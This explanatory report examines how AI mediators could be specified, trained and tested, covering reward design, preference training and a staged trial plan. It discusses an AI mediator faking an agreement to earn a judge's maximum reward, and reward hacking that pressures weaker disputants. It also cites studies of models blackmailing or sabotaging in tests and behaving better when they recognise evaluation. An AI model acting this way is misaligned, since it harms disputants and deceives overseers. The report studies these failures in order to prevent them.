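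A mediator can lower the intensity of an exchange without weakening anyone's claim. A tenant who writes "You've left us freezing for a month. Fix it by Friday or I'm going to the council" is angry, but her message contains no insult or threat of harm, so the mediator should pass it on unchanged. If she adds an insult, the suggested rewording must keep the complaint, the deadline and the warning. It should keep her demand even though disputes in the eBay studies were less likely to settle when people gave commands, because she may be better off with no settlement than with one that leaves the heating off. The mediator should also tell her before the talks that she can go to a court or regulator instead, and it must never require people to be calm before it will hear them.

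This reply works better for one tenant than for 500, because each might be content with her settlement while the landlord carries on as before. A rule about a single conversation can't reveal that pattern, and confidentiality stops the mediator from telling one tenant about another. The operator could publish the number of complaints against each landlord without naming the tenants. If it can't or won't, the objection still holds, and some of these disputes would be better in court, where other people can learn the result.

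### Rules written for one user or a human mediator

Several rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) would suit a mediator. It tells models to acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing ungrounded beliefs that might cause distress, a rule it applies mainly to delusions and mania. It also bans white lies and flattery, and leaves major life decisions to the user. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The approved reply is a question about when the user's feelings began to change, and the rejected reply is simply "yes".

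The rule for conflicting instructions would also need changing for two disputants. When two instructions with the same authority conflict, the model follows the later one. This makes sense for one user who changes their mind, but with Leila and Mark it would give control to whoever wrote last. A mediator's specification should instead require both people to consent to changes in the process, such as adding a grandparent to the chat. Either person alone should be able to ask for a break, a private conversation or an end to the talks.

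Honesty also needs stronger protection than in OpenAI's specification, where it is a default that a developer or user can explicitly override. In one example, a developer has the model deflect questions about which model it is based on. A letting agency that pays for the mediator must not be able to make it mislead tenants. The 2005 Model Standards forbid mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact, and an AI mediator should have the same rule, with no exception for the operator or either disputant.

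Much of what standards for human mediators require is beyond a model's control. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy write in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that online dispute resolution began in the 1990s with e-commerce complaints and has since spread to family and eviction cases. Borrowing a term from earlier writers, they describe technology as a "fourth party" that can support or replace the human third party.

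AFCC covers online dispute resolution, including by chat, and mentions language models, but its rules on technology are for a human mediator who uses such tools. That mediator should get all the parties' informed consent, explain the alternatives and evaluate the tools regularly. If a model replaces the mediator, it can explain itself and ask for consent, but the operator has to secure the data and evaluate the model. AFCC also forbids anyone to mediate family cases without specific training on domestic abuse. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to pass tests on abuse cases before it deals with real families.

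The specification also needs a rule on fees. AFCC forbids mediators from charging fees that depend on the result. An operator that earns money for each settlement has the same conflict of interest, even if its model is neutral.

### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, some AI mediators will also be subject to legal requirements. The AI Act requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. These include systems that help judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital, which helps to interpret the Act, refers to dispute resolution proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

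These requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Some other parts of the Act already apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although in practice enforcement can't begin until each country has set up its authority. Companies that provide or use AI systems must also support their staff in learning about AI.

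The wording is unclear about which mediators count as high-risk. A system that predicts court decisions for a mediation service seems close to the listed use. One that relays messages between two parents and asks for their ideas seems further from it, though any agreement they reach might still have legal effects. Operators therefore have a legal reason to think carefully before letting a mediator assess the merits of a case, in addition to the mixed evidence on evaluation.

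## Training and testing a model against the specification

Developers can put a specification in a model's instructions or train the model on it, adjusting the model so that some messages become more likely than others. For mediation and related work, researchers have trained models to imitate transcripts, to favor the better of two messages, and to earn rewards in practice disputes with simulated people. Each method can also teach the model behavior that isn't in the specification.

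### Written instructions

The easiest method is to put the rules in the text the model reads before the first message. An operator can then rewrite a rule and see the effect the same day, as Bergen and Kraus did when they changed their instructions to reduce flattery.

Lee and colleagues measured how much instructions help in quarrels about cultural values. Six models wrote mediation messages with and without a guide to the speakers' possible attitudes and how to respond to each. A judge model scored the messages from 1 to 5 on how closely they followed the guide's definition of mediation. With the guide, Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 3.75 to 5.00 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.34 to 4.87, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, fell from 4.51 to 3.57. Instructions are therefore a sensible start with a capable model, but developers still have to check that the model follows them.

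### Imitating coded transcripts

Researchers code a transcript by labeling each thing the mediator says by type, such as asking about the facts or praising a concession. Wei and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from the conversation so far, which of 11 strategies the mediator used next. A larger model then wrote a message that carried out the chosen strategy. Because the strategy is chosen separately from the wording, developers can see which one the system picked and correct that choice.

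Lee and colleagues trained models to choose after every turn whether to speak or stay silent, using examples of both. They kept a training example only if the mediator's message improved the simulated speaker's attitude more than a message written without the guide did. Training improved the timing of the messages and, for two of the three models, their content. In the dialogues where a model chose the right moment both before and after training, the judge's score rose from 2.90 to 4.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.06 to 4.21 for Gemma-2-9B. The smallest model's score showed no detectable change.

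A model that learns by imitation also misses whatever the transcripts leave out. Wei and colleagues had a language model reconstruct their dialogues from published cases, gave it the parties' final agreement, and told it that mediation typically ends in agreement. A model trained on these dialogues will have very few examples to learn from in which a mediator rightly stops the mediation. If a specification requires the mediator to stop when someone is afraid, developers would have to write or collect such examples.

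### Comparing pairs of messages

In preference training, people or a judge model compare two possible messages, and the model being trained learns to favour the better one. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) applies this to emotional support. It expands conversations into trees of possible continuations and takes pairs of better and worse strategies from them. This is partly meant to correct models' bias towards certain strategies. Similar pairs could teach a mediator to ask for the disputants' ideas before it proposes terms.

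A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p₁ / q₁) − log(p₂ / q₂)])

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected message, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. At the start, p₁/q₁ and p₂/q₂ are both 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With β at 0.5, doubling the probability of the preferred message and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.41.

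The formula does not identify which difference between the two messages mattered. If the rejected messages are all blunt but stick to the subject, the model can reduce the loss by becoming gentler or by dropping the subject.

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) found a trade-off of this kind in motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people who are ambivalent about a change such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, a counsellor can fail by giving in or by arguing back. The team took 452 such moments from recorded sessions and trained three small models on pairs of replies in which the rejected reply always gave in or argued back. A judge model then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's at 142 moments from topics left out of training.

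Training against arguing made all three models worse at focusing on the client's goal, and only two got better at respecting the client's position. Training against giving in had almost no effect, because the models rarely gave in before training. They did so in fewer than 9% of their replies, while between 24% and 60% were confrontational. Written instructions alone made the replies more respectful without weakening the focus on the goal.

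A developer should therefore find out how a model fails before deciding what to penalise. The study covers small models and single replies to one person, so it doesn't show how large the trade-off would be in a mediator.

### Practice with simulated disputants

Reinforcement learning lets a model try different actions and makes those that lead to higher rewards more likely. After training their system on transcripts, Wei and colleagues had it mediate 1,000 practice disputes between simulated parties. After each of the mediator's turns, a judge model answered a multiple-choice question about whether the situation had worsened, stayed the same, improved or been resolved. The researchers converted the answers into numbers and averaged several to get the reward.

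The table shows results on cases the team kept out of training. The last column is the average movement per party on a four-step scale from denying all responsibility to accepting a resolution.

| Version of the system | Disputes resolved | Average length in turns | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 12.6 | 0.80 |
| After imitating transcripts | 77% | 11.6 | 0.97 |
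| After practice with rewards | 91% | 10.3 | 0.99 |

Imitation improved both resolution and attitudes. Practice then raised the resolution rate by 14 percentage points but hardly changed attitudes, which the reward did not measure directly. The same judge model supplied the reward and classified disputes as resolved or unresolved, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. Eight experienced mediators also checked outcomes, but for a different model.

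Wei and colleagues describe what they call short-cut resolution, in which a mediator ends a dispute on a superficial agreement. In one example, Mr Li's cats attacked his neighbour Mrs Qiu's dog and then bit her. Mr Li would accept only part of the responsibility, while Mrs Qiu still wanted her costs covered fairly. The mediator announced that they had both agreed to compromise, and the judge gave the conversation the maximum reward. This mediator was ChatGPT with a planning prompt and no special training, so the case shows that a mediator can fool the judge, but it doesn't show that training taught it to. Even in the conversation the researchers present as better, Mr Li agrees to pay "part" of the costs and nobody says how much.

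### How each reward goes wrong

Suppose a mediator is trained on simulated disputes between Leila and Mark, the separated parents who argued over Christmas, and earns one point for every agreement. The disputes settle 20% of the time when it presses Mark to concede and 60% of the time when it presses Leila, who is afraid of him. Reinforcement learning will make pressing Leila more common because that earns more points. This will happen even though no instruction mentions her, and the mediator doesn't need any concept of weakness to learn it.

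Satisfaction ratings reward a mediator for flattering each parent in private. Collecting the ratings after both parents have seen the terms, or three months later, would weaken this incentive. But a parent who unknowingly gave up something important may still be satisfied then.

Rewarding a mediator for keeping people calm can teach it to avoid the dispute. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used training pairs in which a soothing rewrite was always preferred to the doctor's original reply. That may suit a worried patient, but a mediator trained on such pairs might answer Mark's complaint about last Christmas with sympathy and never ask Leila about it. If the reward only penalized angry words, the mediator could get a perfect score by passing on no messages.

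A better reward would make a bad agreement worth less than none. Let u be the value of the agreed terms to each parent and d the value of what that parent could expect without an agreement. The reward could then be:

R = the smaller of (u − d) for Leila and (u − d) for Mark, or 0 if they don't agree

Suppose Leila and Mark could each expect a court to give them an arrangement worth 40 points. If Leila gives up the whole fortnight, the terms are worth 10 to her and 100 to Mark, so R is −30. If they split the holiday in a way worth 65 to her and 60 to him, R is 20. Ending without agreement earns 0, which is better than the first result and worse than the second.

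None of the training studies described here used this reward. Researchers can set these values for simulated parents, but real parents may not know their own, and a frightened parent may report that she is happy to give way. Developers should keep some measures out of the reward and watch them during training. If the reward keeps rising while the weaker side's results stay flat or fall, the model is probably learning the wrong thing.

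### Whether training carries over

A mediator trained on disputes about deposits and school holidays will eventually face an unfamiliar one, such as two sisters who both want their mother's ring. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether good behaviour transfers, although it addresses a different problem. It studied fictional tests in which a Claude model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

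Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and explained its decision, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

Another set of examples worked as well with about 1/28 as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, which was quite unlike the tests. The model trained on them also did best in a broader assessment of its behaviour. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

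Training a mediator on near copies of a test can make the test useless for detecting problems. A developer who trains a mediator on 500 variants of the Christmas dispute and then tests it on another will learn little about how it would handle the sisters' dispute over the ring.

Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less hopeful overall, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up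 to 4.7 times larger.

These findings are compatible because the ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could tell at each step whether a method was working. There seems to be no such benchmark for a mediator pressing the weaker disputant, which is a reason to expect Lindsey's warning to apply to mediators until someone builds one.

### Reasons as well as sample cases

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best. Their comparison supports this fairly well, since the AI behaved properly in both sets of examples and only one set included much ethical reasoning. But the examples with reasons may also have been better written in other ways. When the team skipped having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, misbehaviour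 rose to 19%. The rewriting could have added reasons, improved the advice, or both.

For a mediator, an example without reasons would show Leila offering the whole fortnight and the mediator pausing. A model could learn from it to pause at any large concession, or only in disputes about children. A fuller example would explain that the mediator pauses because Leila may be afraid, a question in front of Mark could endanger her, and a needless pause does little harm. Those reasons would also apply if one sister abruptly told the other to keep the ring.

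The closest equivalent to the advice examples would be conversations in which a human mediator describes a hard case and the model suggests what to do and why. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on such conversations makes a model a better mediator.

Developers could also teach a model the specification before any reinforcement learning. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on the constitution still helped after later reinforcement learning. Model spec midtraining, a method listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, applies a similar idea to later alignment training in general.

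Sample cases are still useful for narrow rules that are easy to check. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a specific weakness, such as a known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Developers could likewise train a mediator on thousands of attempts to extract a secret, and add software to block leaks if the training fails.

### A test plan in four stages

A programme could start with written messages, where mistakes hurt nobody, and involve real disputants only after the mediator has passed that stage. Its organisers should set exact limits before each stage, because a disappointing result is easier to excuse if the limits are set afterwards.

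| Stage | Measures | What would stop the programme | What passing would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind rating of skills | Experts' ratings for each rule; leaks of planted secrets; hidden signs of abuse noticed | A leaked secret, a claim to be human, or more missed signs of abuse than professional mediators have | That good messages lead to good results |
| 2. Simulated disputes | Consensus gain; points for the side that does worse; proposals repeated after a refusal | More agreements but worse terms for the weaker side, or failure in a kind of dispute left out of training | That people would react as the simulated disputants do |
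| 3. Randomised trial | Agreements still working after three and twelve months; the weaker party's terms; pressure, fear and harm reported in private | Serious harm that reviewers link to the mediator, or worse terms for weaker parties than professional mediators achieve | That rare harms don't happen, or that the mediator is safe for people the trial excluded |
| 4. Monitored use | Random case reviews; average lean towards one kind of disputant; follow-up of people who settled and people who left | Serious harm, a lasting lean, or worse behaviour after a software update | That the mediator caused the good results |

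A halt need not be permanent, but a retrained model should go back to the first stage, since fixing one behaviour can damage another.

### Ratings and simulations

In the first stage, professional mediators and the model write messages for the same disputes, and experts rate them without knowing who wrote each one. The messages should be edited to a similar length and layout before the experts see them, because differences could reveal which ones the model wrote. Other raters should read each message from a disputant's point of view, because a sentence that seems neutral to an expert may not seem neutral to someone in the dispute.

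Raters agree more when they have to point to evidence. In Chen, Shen and Tang's study, two judge models agreed poorly on whether a reply kept the client's goal alive (a kappa of 0.33) until they had to quote the words that did so, which raised agreement to 0.60. The team also checked that its judge scored replies from sessions that experts considered good higher than replies from poor ones. People testing mediators could similarly include a few deliberately biased messages and discard any scoring method that misses them.

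The second stage should use different models from those in training to play and score the disputants, so that a mediator can't pass by exploiting the quirks of one scoring model. Some simulated disputes should have no acceptable deal, and in those the mediator should pass if it lets the talks end. The simulator also needs to be chosen carefully, because models differ in how well they act out assigned personas. The seven models that Yun and colleagues compared scored between 70% and 87%.

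Training on real conversations can make simulated people more lifelike. *DeEscalWild* (2026) fine-tuned small models to play civilians in police encounters. With GPT-5.4 as judge, one model's realism score rose from 61.2 to 67.4, and its score for responding plausibly to de-escalation rose from 56.7 to 62.4. But a tenant arguing with a flatmate has different reasons to calm down than a civilian facing a police officer does, so training simulated people for mediation would require recordings of mediation.

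### A trial with real disputants

The third stage randomly assigns each pair of consenting disputants to the AI mediator, a professional mediator or no mediator. Everyone knows which they have, because hiding an AI mediator from people in a real dispute would break the specification's first rule. Pairs without a mediator can still negotiate or go to court, or have mediation later if they want it. Specialists screen everyone for abuse beforehand, and a trained person watches the AI mediator's cases and can step in. The trial therefore tests the model with these safeguards in place, so an operator who later removes the human observer can't rely on its results.

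A trial should also pay its professional mediators the same amount whatever the outcome. Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus that depended on the joint gains achieved and was zero if a disputant walked away, which gave the mediators a reason to discourage people from leaving.

To measure whether agreements last, researchers should count every dispute that entered the trial, including those that never settled. Suppose the AI mediator and the professionals each take 100 disputes. The AI mediator settles 80, and 60 of those agreements still work a year later. The professionals settle 60, and 54 still work. The AI mediator produced more lasting agreements, although a smaller share of its agreements lasted (75% compared with 90%). Neither figure shows whether the terms were fair, since a frightened person may keep to a bad agreement for years.

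The trial should measure fairness to the weaker party separately. Before disputes are randomly assigned, researchers could record who has a lawyer, who writes less fluently, who has less money and who is afraid of the other party. Experts who don't know which trial group a case belongs to could then compare the weaker party's terms with what a court would probably have ordered. The trial should also be large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, which for settlement rates may mean hundreds of disputes in each group.

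Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of n disputes leads to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a trial of 300 disputes with the AI mediator, that is about 1%, or 100 cases in 10,000 disputes.

### Monitored use

The fourth stage can detect such rare harms if the operator looks for them. Since few people complain about bias, reviewers should read a random sample of cases, with the disputants' consent, and contact both people separately some months later. The follow-up should include people who left without an agreement. They may have had the worst experience and may be the least likely to answer.

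This stage has no comparison group, so a high settlement rate could just mean that people with easy disputes choose the service. If demand exceeds capacity, the operator could decide by lottery who gets the AI mediator first and compare their outcomes with those of people still waiting.

### When the model suspects a test

Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than they do in use. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. There were at least three possible explanations. The model might have become safer, it might have recognised the tests, or its training on similar scenarios might have fixed only the behaviour the tests measured. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Lindsey's team then helped with the audit by changing the model's internal activity as it ran, to reduce its awareness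 of being tested.

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it suspects a test. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model could suspect a test and never mention it.

Simulated disputes are probably the easiest test stage for the model to recognise, because simulated people write differently from real ones. Testers could mix in past disputes whose participants have given permission, though the mediator's messages can't change how those people replied. The trial is harder to recognise if the operator uses the same software and instructions as in ordinary use and doesn't tell the model that researchers are watching.

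An operator can check directly whether simulated results hold in real disputes by counting the same behaviours at every stage. If the mediator repeats a refused proposal in 1% of simulated disputes but 6% of real ones, the operator should stop relying on the simulated result, whatever the cause. The mediator might behave better when a dispute looks like a test, or real people might refuse in ways the simulation never included.
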